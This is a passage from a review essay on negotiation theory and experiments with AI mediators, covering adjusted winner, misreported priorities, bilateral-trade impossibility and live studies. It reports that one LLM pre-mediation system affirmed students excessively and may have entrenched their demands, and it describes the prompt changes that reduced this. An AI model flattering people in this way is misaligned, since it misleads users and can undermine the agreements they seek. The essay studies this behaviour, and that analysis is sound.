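The answer is 100/108, or about 93 per cent. Ann and Bob each get 60.2 points, compared with 50 each if they had split every good in half.

The adjusted winner procedure always produces a Pareto-efficient result in which both parties get equal points and neither wants to swap shares. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, prove that no other procedure that splits at most one good achieves both Pareto efficiency and equal points. In a later version of *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, Pacuit, Parikh and Salame (2005) show that each party gets at least 50 points, and exactly 50 only if their weights are identical. Both parties get more points as their priorities diverge.

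Giving both sides equal points can lower their joint total, but it also makes the deal easier to accept. Ann and Bob had 125 points between them before the mediator equalized their shares, and 120.4 afterwards. For the bakers who weight the oven and storeroom 80/20 and 60/40, the swap with the most joint points left B worse off than an even split. Adjusted Winner instead gives B the storeroom and 29 per cent of the oven time, which leaves each baker with 57.1 points. With the average weights from the jersey dispute, leaving out apologies, Adjusted Winner produces a refund of about 89 per cent, with only the buyer's review withdrawn. That deal is worth about 50.5 points to each side.

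A short computer program can do all this, so finding trades among listed issues doesn't require a language model when an experimenter has supplied the weights.

### When the parties hide their priorities

These guarantees hold only for the weights the parties declare. Salame and colleagues repeat an example from Brams and Taylor in which Ann and Bob divide a Matisse and a Picasso. Ann's true weights are 75 for the Matisse and 25 for the Picasso, and Bob's are the reverse. If both are honest, each gets their preferred painting.

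Now suppose that Ann knows Bob's weights and pretends to care mostly about the Picasso. She declares 26 points for the Matisse, just enough to outbid Bob's 25, and 74 for the Picasso. She still wins the Matisse, but by her declared points she has only 26 to Bob's 75, so the mediator compensates her with a third of the Picasso.

| Ann declares (Matisse/Picasso) | Bob declares | Ann's true points | Bob's true points | Joint points |
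|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 25/75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 26/74 | 25/75 | 83.2 | 50.3 | 133.6 |
| 26/74 | 74/26 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In the last row, both try the same trick and each ends up with the wrong painting. They would have done twice as well by sharing both paintings equally. Under the declared weights, however, each gets 74 points, so a mediator relying on those weights would rate the trade as excellent.

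Pacuit and colleagues point out that honesty is the only safe policy here, because an honest party gets at least 50 true points whatever the other declares. But a party can sometimes get more points by lying. Aziz and colleagues study what happens when both parties know each other's weights and each makes the best response to the other's declaration. If one party may decide how to break ties, stable outcomes always exist, and their joint points are at least three-quarters of the honest total. However, parties who know each other's weights have much less need of a mediator, and Aziz and colleagues leave the case of private weights to future research.

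A mediator can also choose a procedure that makes lying less attractive. Under another of Brams and Taylor's procedures, Proportional Allocation, the parties share each good in proportion to the points they declare for it. If Ann and Bob were both honest, each would get 62.5 points. If Ann alone told the same lie as before, she would get only about 51. However, when both are honest, each gets 12.5 points less than under Adjusted Winner.

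Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) argue in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* that some loss of this kind is generally unavoidable. They imagine two people dividing food and sports equipment. One of them either loves both, the equipment especially, or cares little about either and mildly prefers the food. If the mediator gave nearly everything to someone who claimed to love both, everyone would make that claim. The mediator can discourage pretenders by giving less food than would be efficient to anyone who claims to love both, since pretenders mainly want food. But someone who truly loves both then gets the same inefficient package.

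At that point both parties would like to renegotiate. But if they expect to, the inefficient package no longer deters anybody from lying. This is a problem for Raiffa's post-settlement settlement, because parties who expect an outsider to improve their deal later may have more reason to mislead the mediator at first. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that the division depends only on what people say, so a mediator who can check a claim, for example from a baker's delivery records, is less constrained.

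### The limit on voluntary trade

The best-known result on private information comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). When a seller and a buyer bargain over one indivisible object, and each knows only his or her own value for it, no procedure can produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then. The result assumes that each party regards the other's value as an independent random draw from a range in which every value is possible, and that the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not benefit both. It also assumes that both parties are risk neutral, value money dollar for dollar, and act in their own interest given how the other behaves. Either may refuse to take part if he or she expects to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money.

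This result covers any conversation with an AI mediator, however skilful. A mediator could match the results of any procedure by asking each party for a confidential report, working out how the parties would have behaved under that procedure, and imposing the terms they would have reached. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no system of confidential reports can succeed.

Suppose a used oven is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the seller and to the buyer, with every amount equally likely. A mediator can get the seller to report honestly by paying the highest price at which the sale would still have gone through, which is the buyer's value. The mediator can do the same with the buyer by charging the lowest such price, which is the seller's value. If the oven is worth $400 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the mediator pays out $600 and takes in $400. The $200 shortfall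 equals the whole gain from the trade, and nobody will cover it without an outside subsidy.

If we measure values in thousands of dollars and write d for the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, the probability density of d is 1 − d for d between 0 and 1. A mediator who could arrange every worthwhile sale would produce an expected gain of

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 0 to 1, = 1/6

or about $167 per pair, counting pairs who don't trade as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best feasible procedure produces a sale only when d is at least 1/4. The expected gain is then

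∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

or about $141. The parties lose 16 per cent of the possible gains but 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, because the sales that fail are the ones with least to gain. A settlement rate can therefore make a mediator look much worse than it is.

Splitting the difference achieves this maximum. In a game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the oven at $400 asks for about $517 and a buyer who values it at $600 offers about $483, so they miss a sale that would benefit both. But for these ranges of values, no other voluntary and unsubsidised procedure does better on average. When price is the only issue, a mediator who splits the difference may be doing as well as anyone can.

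The outcome is worse if the go-between wants to make money. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker who controls the only channel for trade, and sets the terms to maximise profit, will arrange a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $500 more than the seller does. The expected gains are then half what they would be under full efficiency. A company that sold AI mediation and took a cut of each deal would have a similar incentive if its customers had nowhere else to go.

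One of the theorem's conditions fits mediation well, because a party to mediation can walk out. Earlier work cited by Myerson and Satterthwaite found procedures that are fully efficient without a subsidy but leave some people expecting to do worse than with no trade. A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, could not hold those people to the result. Other conditions often fail. The theorem doesn't apply if both sides are certain to gain from settling, for example because a lawsuit would cost each of them more than the sum in dispute. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough, and that realistic amounts of risk aversion can be enough.

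### Several issues at once

The impossibility doesn't automatically extend to disputes over several issues. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) uses theory and laboratory experiments to study parties who know the largest total gain available but not which package produces it. They can reach efficient agreements if they are free to propose whole packages, but every equilibrium is inefficient if they negotiate each issue separately.

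The bakers show why knowing the total helps. Suppose they know that the best package is worth 160 points to them combined, but neither knows the other's weights. A can list every package worth 80 points to A and let B choose. If the list is honest, it includes a package worth 80 points to B. If B finds nothing on it worth more than 60, B can tell that A is asking for more than half the total.

Parties can reach efficient agreements without a mediator. In *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016) find that parties do so in all equilibria, without a specially designed procedure, if they have a rich enough set of possible offers and enough information about the total gain. In the laboratory bargaining reported in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) found that people often traded the efficient set of issues without full information,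 as long as they could make deals on bundles. More information raised agreement rates when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks. A mediator might therefore do some good just by keeping the issues together and telling the parties roughly how much they could gain, though telling them more won't always help.

Whether an efficient deal is possible also depends on who owns what. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) keep the requirements of voluntary participation and no subsidy but give the parties two different assets to trade. If the assets are worth more together than apart and one party owns both, efficiency is impossible, because the pair should never be split and so is in effect a single object. If each party owns one, efficiency is sometimes possible, because each may be willing to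 pay more to complete the pair than the other needs for giving up a single asset. The results are reversed for assets that are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two neighbours bargaining with each other over adjoining plots that are worth more as one site may thus have better prospects of an efficient deal than a landowner selling both plots to one buyer.

### Searching among linked issues

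Even honest parties can miss the best agreement when the value of one term depends on another. Suppose the two bakers get 50 points each from their present arrangement. Moving the baking to the afternoon would reduce this to 20, because the bread would be cold by morning. Buying small ovens for the shops would reduce it to 45, because the ovens would cost money and stand idle. Doing both would raise it to 85, because the bakers could half-bake the loaves in the afternoon and finish them at their shops in the morning. A mediator who proposes one change at a time will never get them to agree to both, because they will reject either change by itself.

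*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated this problem using single-text mediation, in which a mediator writes one draft and revises it after both sides respond. Each contract could include or omit any of 100 clauses, so there were about 10³⁰ possible contracts. The mediator began with a random contract and added or removed one clause at a time, keeping a change only if both simulated parties preferred it. This achieved 98 per cent of the best possible joint value when the clauses were independent, but only 87 per cent when the value of each clause depended on others.

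Klein and colleagues then let the parties accept some worse drafts early on, so that they could pass through bad contracts on the way to good ones. The method is called simulated annealing. The chance of accepting a worse draft is

probability = e^(−loss / temperature)

and the temperature falls over time until the party accepts only improvements. When both parties behaved like this, joint value rose to 98 per cent of the maximum. But a stubborn party facing a flexible one got 99 per cent of its own best result and left the other with 51 per cent, so each had a reason to be stubborn.

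The solution was to have the mediator sometimes pursue drafts that the parties had rejected, while the parties voted purely in their own interest. They also marked each vote as strong or weak, and a strong acceptance from one side could override a weak rejection from the other. Joint value reached about 99 per cent. A party could still cheat by marking every vote as strong, which gave it 93 per cent of its own best result and an honest opponent 66 per cent.

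Klein and colleagues countered this by counting how often each side got its way over the other's objection and never letting either get more than three ahead. An exaggerator then got 78 per cent against an honest opponent's 81, because it used up its wins on changes that hardly mattered to it. The result is encouraging, and a human or AI mediator could easily copy the rule. However, Klein and colleagues tested only some kinds of exaggeration, and their simulation ran for a fixed number of drafts with no party walking out.

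The number of drafts is a bigger obstacle to using the method with people. The flexible search took about 800 proposals to settle down, partly because the changes were random. Robu and Klein search more systematically by mapping which issues affect each other. Suppose that 21 yes-or-no issues form two clusters of ten, connected only through the remaining issue. Checking every package would take 2²¹, or 2,097,152, evaluations. If the mediator fixes the connecting issue one way, finds the best terms for each cluster separately, and then does the same with the issue fixed the other way, it needs only

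2 × (2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰) = 4,096

evaluations. The same idea works with more clusters and more connecting issues, and it is certain to find the package with the highest summed utility.

With 50 issues and 50 links, this took about 61,000 questions on average when a few issues had most of the links, and about 807,000 when the links were random. No person would answer that many. Asking the parties only which of two packages they prefer, instead of what each is worth, took four to five and a half times as many questions. Robu and Klein's model includes a payment between the parties, which can compensate someone who does badly under the package with the highest sum. Without a payment, that package may be worse for one side than a plain compromise. Their mediator assumes the parties answer truthfully and can consider only the issues it starts with.

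### What a language model could add

Once a mediator has reliable weights, a list of issues and a map of how they interact, ordinary software can look for the trades. A language model could help supply these inputs. Few people can put a value on a package of 50 terms, but most can describe a bad week at work. From such a conversation, a model could estimate their weights, rule out drafts they would obviously reject and work out which issues depend on each other. Klein and colleagues suggested asking the parties directly about these dependencies, and in the example with 21 issues, knowing them reduces the search by a factor of 512.

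A conversation doesn't remove the reasons for lying, though. Someone who would pretend on a form to want the Picasso can do the same in a chat. A model might detect inconsistencies that a form would miss, or people might trust it enough not to want to deceive it, but experiments would have to show whether either happens.

The other possible contribution is to propose options that aren't on the list, which these procedures can't do. Pacuit and colleagues give the example of a car that Ann and Bob both value at 100 points. Adjusted Winner splits it in half, for 50 points each. But suppose they both want it only at weekends, and their plans clash on half of them. If they share the car and take turns on those weekends, each has it for three-quarters of the times they need it, which is worth 75 points. A mediator can discover this by asking them when they need the car. Ann and Bob may still haggle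 over who gets it when their plans clash, and each will then have a reason to exaggerate how often that happens.

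## Experiments with people in disputes and negotiations

Testing whether an AI mediator helps people trade concessions requires putting one into a live dispute and scoring the agreement by how much each party values each issue. Hale and Gratch did this with the jersey dispute, comparing the AI mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator.

### An AI mediator in the jersey dispute

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller. The buyer was always played by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and the buyer's weights were the same every time. In earlier versions of the exercise, talks typically broke down when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger. Many human buyers never got angry, so using a simulated buyer gave the mediators more to do. The sellers learned only afterwards that the buyer was an AI.

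The AI mediator consisted of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, both more than a year old when the paper appeared in September 2026. The smaller one read each new message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger one wrote a message to both parties. The human mediators were other online workers without professional training. Both kinds of mediator had the same instructions, which were to let the parties settle by themselves if they could, and to step in if the talk turned hostile, reached a deadlock, rested on a misunderstanding or involved an unreasonable demand, or if somebody asked for help.

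Both kinds of mediator could also see how the buyer and the seller had divided their 100 points. The human mediators had a reason to use this information because their bonus rose from $1.50 to $3.00 with the share of integrative potential the parties realised. They earned no bonus if either party walked away.

| Mediator | Settled | Walked away | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
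| None | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI group had the fewest impasses. It settled 29 of its 55 disputes, compared with the 25 it would have settled at the unmediated group's rate. If mediation had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.53). There were too few disputes to rule out either that the AI mediator prevents a quarter or more of all impasses or that it causes some. Hale and Gratch say that they could not show an effect on impasses.

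The more relevant result concerns joint points. Hale and Gratch expected an AI mediator to do best where there was most to trade, so they fitted a regression to the 105 mediated disputes:

joint points = a + b × AI + c × potential + d × (AI × potential)

Here AI is 1 for an AI mediator and 0 for a human one, and potential is the dispute's integrative potential, which varied because sellers chose their own weights. The interaction, d, is how much the AI mediator's lead over the human grows when integrative potential rises by one standard deviation. It was 0.37 standard deviations for joint points (p = 0.056, just short of the usual threshold for significance), 0.39 for the seller's points (p = 0.04) and 0.27 for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

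All three estimates are positive, so the AI mediator doesn't seem to have helped sellers at the buyer's expense. The significant result is also the one for the human party, whose weights were his or her own. But only one of the three outcomes Hale and Gratch tested passed the significance threshold, and it did so narrowly. The result is promising but needs a larger experiment.

### More deals or better deals

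Walk-aways score zero, so the AI mediator's results could come from more deals instead of better ones. Even if every settlement in both groups were worth 95 joint points, the AI group would average 50 points and the human group 40.

The interaction could also arise from settlement rates alone. If half of the disputes score zero and the other half 95, the standard deviation is about 47 points, so a coefficient of 0.37 corresponds to about 18 points. If the AI mediator's lead in settlement rate grew by 18 or 19 percentage points with each standard deviation of integrative potential, that would account for the whole interaction, even if every deal were equally good.

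Some of those extra settlements might be successful trades. A seller who mainly wants a bad review removed may be about to walk away when the mediator suggests offering a refund in exchange. But the seller might also have stayed because the mediator was polite. To distinguish these explanations, Hale and Gratch would have to compare the settlement terms, and only 50 disputes settled, 29 with an AI mediator and 21 with a human one.

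The regression also leaves out the 59 disputes without a mediator, so we can't tell from it whether the AI mediator created value or the human mediators destroyed it. Untrained strangers who interrupted six times could easily have annoyed a seller who was about to make a sensible offer, and the disputes with human mediators did have the highest impasse rate. If that happened, the AI mediator could look good in the regression without improving on what the parties would have achieved alone. Hale and Gratch have the weights and outcomes for the unmediated disputes, so they could compare these with the AI-mediated disputes without recruiting anyone.

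The experiment also does not test whether an AI mediator can discover priorities, because the mediators could see them on the screen. With the same weights, Adjusted Winner would have found an efficient division in a fraction of a second. The mediators had the harder job of persuading a seller who was already shouting to accept one, but most real mediators also have to find out the weights.

A mediator's success with GPT-4o as the simulated buyer may also depend on behaviour that human buyers don't share. About half of the disputes ended in a walk-away, whereas Hale and Gratch put the rate among human pairs in the original exercise at about one in five. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) gives a rate of 13 per cent for human pairs and shows that the rate varies widely between models when they play both sides. Pairs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet never walked away,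 while pairs of GPT-4.1 did so 22 per cent of the time and pairs of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 53 per cent.

### What the mediators proposed

The clearest difference between the mediators was how often they suggested trade-offs. The AI mediator suggested one at 38 per cent of its opportunities to step in and the human mediators at 7 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The AI stepped in about as often as the humans, 7.1 times per dispute compared with 6.2.

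The AI mediator may have suggested more trade-offs partly because it put more into each message. Hale and Gratch had a language model label the messages for several kinds of content, such as asking for clarification or suggesting an action. The AI's messages fitted 3.1 categories on average and the humans' fitted 1.1, so the AI's had more chances to include a trade-off. But the AI's messages included trade-offs about five times as often as the humans' while fitting only about three times as many categories, so the AI does seem to have favoured trade-offs.

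In the published examples, the AI mediator typically restated what each side wanted and then offered two complete packages to choose from. These included the store credit and the return of the jersey, neither of which the scoring system had an option for. Two people who agreed on the store credit would have had to record it as no refund or a partial one. The human mediators in the published examples only called for compromises, or for giving up something else, without saying what.

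At least one human mediator did suggest a specific option. In a dialogue that Hale and Gratch print to illustrate an impasse, the mediator asks whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the item. The seller says "absolutely", and the buyer agrees too, provided that the seller's review is removed. They then argue over an apology, the seller says that he or she doesn't negotiate with customers like this, and the dispute ends in a walk-away worth zero points. The mediator found the same option as the AI, but the score doesn't reflect this because the parties were too angry to close the deal.

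The AI mediator's trades were also not always good. In the package with the store credit, the buyer apologises and the seller removes their own review, but the buyer's review stays up. For a seller with average weights, the buyer's review matters about twice as much as the seller's own. If a half refund replaced the credit and the buyer also removed their review, the buyer would have 44.5 points, compared with at most 41.4 under the AI's package, even if store credit were as good as cash. The seller would have 64.9, compared with at most 54. This seller may have had unusual weights, but a mediator can evidently propose a trade and miss a better one.

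The issue list and the published messages both leave out a more obvious solution. *KODIS* (2025) reproduces the original instructions for the role, in which the buyer's nephew is terminally ill and a devoted fan of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The buyer paid $75 for a replica of Bryant's jersey, received another player's, and asked the seller to send the right one. A refund would leave the nephew without a present. A mediator who asked about the interest behind the demand might have suggested that the seller find a Bryant jersey and send it quickly, in return for the wrong jersey and a corrected review.

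Hale and Gratch also found that the AI mediator calmed sellers down. They had a language model estimate how much of each message expressed anger, fear or sadness. The combined share fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, with no significant change around the human mediators' messages. However, when people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The experiment doesn't establish that calmer sellers made better trades, or that the suggested trades caused the higher scores, and Hale and Gratch leave both questions to future studies.

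### Earlier studies of when and how to step in

The live experiment grew out of two studies in which no AI mediated a dispute. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues first had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished jersey disputes between people, one exchange at a time, and rate the need for a mediator from one to ten. GPT-4 could recognise disputes that were going badly. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.2 in those that settled, and they were higher when the parties later reported more frustration.

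Next, people read some of the same dialogues and wrote the message they would have sent as a mediator. The researchers took 20 disputes in which both a person and the model had chosen to step in, and showed each of 106 judges one dispute with both messages, without saying who had written which. Of the judges, 71 chose the model's message as more effective and 35 chose the person's. They also rated the model's messages more likely to lead to a resolution, at an average of 7.4 out of ten against 6.3 for the people's. But the judges were onlookers guessing at the messages' effect, and a message can make a settlement more likely by pushing both sides towards a compromise.

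In the second study, 98 human pairs argued over the jersey with a third person as mediator. When the mediator stepped in, 81 per cent of the pairs settled, compared with 77 per cent when the mediator stayed silent, which was not a significant difference. Mediators still rated themselves higher than the buyers and sellers did.

Hale and colleagues then asked whether people who mediated more like a model got better results. GPT-4o read each dialogue, without the mediator's messages, and marked where it would have stepped in. The researchers measured the gap between the two patterns by keeping a running count after each message:

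distance = sum over all messages of |human interventions so far − model interventions so far|

The distance between the mediator's timing and the model's is two if the mediator stepped in once, after the third message, and the model would have done so after the fifth. Among the half of the disputes where the timing was closest, 11 per cent ended in an impasse, compared with 29 per cent in the other half. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but greater similarity on a second measure, which compared the mediator's reasons for stepping in with the model's, did predict fewer impasses (p = 0.013). The parties also reported feeling better about the outcome, the process and the relationship when their mediator was more like the model on either measure.

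These results are weaker evidence for AI mediation than they seem, because an easy dispute can produce both a small distance and a settlement. When two people chat politely and reach a deal, there is little reason for the mediator or the model to interrupt. If neither does, the distance is zero and the mediator counts as a perfect match. In a long, bitter argument, the timing of the mediator and the model can differ at many points, and someone is also more likely to walk away without a deal. The researchers would need to compare disputes that were equally heated before the mediator first spoke.

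The two studies suggest that a model can detect trouble and write a message that outsiders find helpful. Neither measured joint points, so evidence about trades had to come from the later experiment with live AI mediators.

### Learning what people want before they meet

A real mediator usually has to ask the parties about their priorities. Many mediators do some of this in pre-mediation, before the first joint session. Each party talks to the mediator alone, works out what matters most and thinks about what the others may want. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for this stage and compared it with professional mediators.

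Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. One roommate needed strict quiet and wanted guests only once a week. The other could live with noise except before exams and was happy to have guests several days a week. The two also preferred different cleaning jobs. These differences left room for trades, such as accepting strict quiet hours in return for more visitors. Twenty students talked with the AI and 18 with a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes each.

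The AI system used GPT-4o in four roles. One copy talked with the student, first about priorities and possible trade-offs, then about the roommates' point of view and the student's confidence. A second estimated the student's priorities and state of mind from the conversation. A third checked each message before the student saw it. A fourth wrote a report for the human mediator who would run the joint session. The first copy had instructions to ask questions and not to propose solutions, so the system was more facilitative than Hale and Gratch's AI mediator.

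The system was better than the professionals at working out what students thought. Bergen and Kraus measured the error in the usual way:

error = √[average of (estimate − student's own rating)²]

On scales from one to five, the AI's error was 0.61, 36 per cent lower than the human mediators' 0.95. Its estimates improved as the conversation went on. This is direct evidence that a language model can, in ten minutes, do part of the job of turning ordinary conversation into weights.

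The test was easy in some respects. Only three of the eleven scales the system estimated concerned the importance of the issues. The others included trust in the mediator and confidence about the outcome, so the overall error doesn't show how accurately the system judged the importance of the issues. The students also had no reason to mislead anyone, since the roommates didn't exist and there was no negotiation to win. The priorities of someone who pretended to care about quiet hours in order to be allowed more visitors would be harder to estimate.

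Students in both groups reported more trust in the mediator afterwards and more confidence in an outcome that would benefit everyone. Those who had talked to the AI also felt better prepared to stick to their principles and handle frustration, while those who had talked to a professional felt more confident about negotiating. Neither conversation made students feel better prepared to understand the other side, which is the most useful part of preparation for finding trades.

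Some students probably left these questions unanswered, which would mean the comparisons rest on even fewer people than the stated 38. If all 20 people in the AI group had given whole-number ratings, each average would be a multiple of 0.05, but the group's published average for trust after the conversation was 3.47. All of the AI group's averages are consistent with 15 respondents, and all of the human group's are consistent with 11.

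### Affirmation and entrenchment

The AI system affirmed what students said more often than the professionals did, a fault that could cancel the benefit of knowing people's priorities. Bergen and Kraus found affirmations, such as calling a preference reasonable, in 36.6 per cent of the AI's messages and 18.9 per cent of the professionals'. Several students said the AI was too positive.

Students also rated the importance of each issue before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings rose by 0.20 points after talking to the AI and fell by 0.36 after talking to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment, meaning that students had become more attached to their demands, and the fall as greater flexibility.

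Entrenchment matters because logrolling only works if each side has something it cares less about and can give away. Suppose one roommate rates the importance of quiet hours at five and guests at two, while the other does the reverse. If we convert each roommate's ratings to shares of 100 points, the more important issue is worth 71 and the other 29. If each gets their way on the issue they care about more, both have 71 points, compared with 50 if they split everything. Now suppose that after a friendly chat, both raise their rating of the minor issue from two to four. The same trade then gives each of them only 56 points, so they have much less reason to make it.

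People who come to care strongly about more of their demands are also more likely to reject packages they would have accepted before. A mediator who privately tells each party that its wishes are reasonable may therefore leave both parties confident but with less to trade, even though each private conversation would seem to have gone well.

The shifts that Bergen and Kraus measured are much smaller than those in this example. If only the minor issue moved, and by the average amount, a rise of 0.20 would lower the value of the roommates' trade from 71 points each to 69, and a fall of 0.36 would raise it to 75. An average over three issues also doesn't show which ones moved. If students who talked to the AI became surer of their main priority and didn't change on the other issues, the room for trading would have grown. Evidence of harm would be a rise on the issues that people had been willing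 to give up.

The experiment also can't show that affirmation caused the rise. The AI and the professionals differed in many other ways, and Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the difference in importance ratings. Affirmation is a plausible explanation, since people who hear that they are right have little reason to reconsider, but the evidence for it is one small comparison.

Bergen and Kraus then tried to fix the fault. They told the system to affirm only when it was useful, to push back on vague answers, to press students harder on how the roommates might see things, and to ask how likely their plans were to succeed. They also set stricter rules for the copy that checked messages. It rejected 22.2 per cent of messages under the new rules, up from 2.6 per cent in the first study, where the rate was probably low because each affirming remark was harmless by itself.

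Another 22 students used the revised system, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the professionals' rate. Students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41 out of five. Their confidence in a good outcome for everyone (3.68 to 4.09, p = 0.07), trust in the mediator (3.00 to 3.41, p = 0.21) and readiness to stay true to their principles (3.77 to 4.09, p = 0.18) also rose, but not by statistically significant amounts. Bergen and Kraus suggest that people may be less ready to trust a less flattering system.

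The second study gives no figures for the importance of the issues, although the first study's figures were the reason for changing the prompts. We therefore don't know whether students leave the conversation more willing to trade, only that a developer can make a model flatter people less and that students still leave feeling confident. Students in both studies stopped before negotiating, so there were no agreements to score.

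Since the system talks to only one party and has no information about the others' priorities, it can't identify a trade alone. Bergen and Kraus designed it this way so that copies could prepare every party at once, and they intend a human mediator to read the reports. That mediator would have to notice that one roommate's minor issue is another's main one. The report instructions don't make this easy, because they specify "potential compromise areas" and not possible exchanges.

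### AI advice to both sides

The largest gain in joint value from a language model was in an experiment without a mediator. Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, had 120 senior executives negotiate a simulated business deal as buyers and sellers. In each pair, neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides had help from a language model. Rana reports the results in AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *The Future of Negotiation*, an episode of his podcast. When only one side had help, buyers with a model did 48.2 per cent better than their counterparts and sellers 40.6 per cent better. When both had help, joint gains were 84.4 per cent higher than in pairs without a model, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 per cent.

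Executives used the model mainly to prepare. After two and a half hours of training in how to use it for negotiation, they spent an hour imagining the other side's interests, rehearsing the talks and anticipating objections. They then negotiated for 35 minutes, with one three-minute break when they could consult the model again.

The meaning of the 84.4 per cent increase depends on the baseline from which gains are counted. When the bakers with opposite priorities stop splitting everything and trade the oven for the storeroom, their joint points rise from 100 to 160, an increase of 60 per cent. If each baker could have had 40 points without any agreement, the same trade raises their joint gain over having no agreement from 20 to 80, an increase of 300 per cent. The share of the possible gain that the executives realised would be easier to interpret. The groups were also small, with 15 pairs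 in each if the 60 pairs were spread evenly over the four arrangements.

It is also unclear how the executives found the extra value. In the podcast episode, Rana says they shared less information with each other, but according to a summary of the paper in the same episode, which he had Claude write, information sharing increased by 28.7 per cent. If the executives shared more, the model may simply have encouraged them to do what negotiation courses have always taught, but if they shared less, they must have guessed the other side's priorities well enough to arrive with good packages. Rana favours the second explanation in AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, where he says both sides had already explored the possible solutions with their models. He adds that the idea needs much more research. He also has a commercial interest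 in the answer, since he builds AI tools that help sales and procurement teams prepare for negotiations.

Training and an hour of structured preparation might have helped the executives even without a language model. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) included the kind of comparison needed to test this. In the study, 267 people prepared for a conversation with their employer, such as asking for a raise, using a purpose-built AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook with the same negotiation advice as the coach. People found the handbook easier to use than either AI system and felt more empowered by it. The study measured how people felt about their preparation, so the AI systems might still have led to better deals. But the results show why AI advisers need to be tested against good written advice.

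In another experiment, giving everyone AI advice produced no extra value. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so they could all gain by swapping chips they valued less for chips they valued more, but nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others could accept or refuse. Every group played three games: one with an AI adviser that recommended proposals, one with an AI coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and one with an AI delegate that could play for them. Players could always ignore the AI and act for themselves.

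Access to the adviser had practically no effect on the group's total gain (p = 0.888). Only access to the delegate raised it significantly, although 44 per cent of players preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent preferred the delegate. The same model powered the adviser, the coach and the delegate, and its proposals would have created more joint value than the players' own. But players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to the kind of trades people make without help.

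Rana's executives may have done better because they had an hour to study the advice and could then talk to the other side, while the chip traders could only make offers and accept or refuse them. Still, the result is a warning for mediation, because two people have to accept a mediator's proposal. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator proposed trades at more than a third of its opportunities, and nearly half of its disputes still ended without a deal.

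Advising both sides differs from mediating in what information the AI has and whose interests it serves. If each baker has an adviser, one adviser has the information that A cares most about the oven, and the other that B cares most about the storeroom. Neither adviser can tell that these priorities are compatible until one of the bakers reveals a priority or guesses the other's. Each adviser also has a reason to recommend hiding that priority, because its client may get more in return for conceding something the client only appears to value. Rana's executives had a large advantage over counterparts without a model, which suggests that the advice was good for winning a bigger share.

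A mediator hears both sides' priorities and can propose the trade that fits them as its own idea, so neither baker has to reveal anything to the other. Rana's experiment could test this by adding a group in which both executives spend their hour of preparation with the same model, which then proposes a package to the pair. Bergen and Kraus plan a similar test, in which they would run their system with every party to a dispute at once and see whether the combined reports help a human mediator in the joint session.

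## Simulated disputes and negotiations between models

The live experiment with the jersey dispute produced only 50 settlements, too few to compare the terms that different mediators obtained. Researchers who replace the people with language models can run one dispute hundreds of times and give every party known preferences, which should help show which mediators find trades. But the main simulated tests of AI mediators measure how far the parties agree, not what the agreement is worth to them. The better evidence about value comes from simulations without a mediator, in which models bargain for points.

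### Harvard's teaching cases

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six teaching cases from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. In one, a health-care organisation and a drug company negotiate a contract for a new antidepressant. In another, an airline that has cancelled some of its planes renegotiates a billion-dollar order for engines. The rest concern a hospital's drug policy after two lawsuits, a new management model at a second hospital, a technology company's information system, and a river basin in its third year of drought. Each case has three to six parties and three to five issues, with two to five options per issue.

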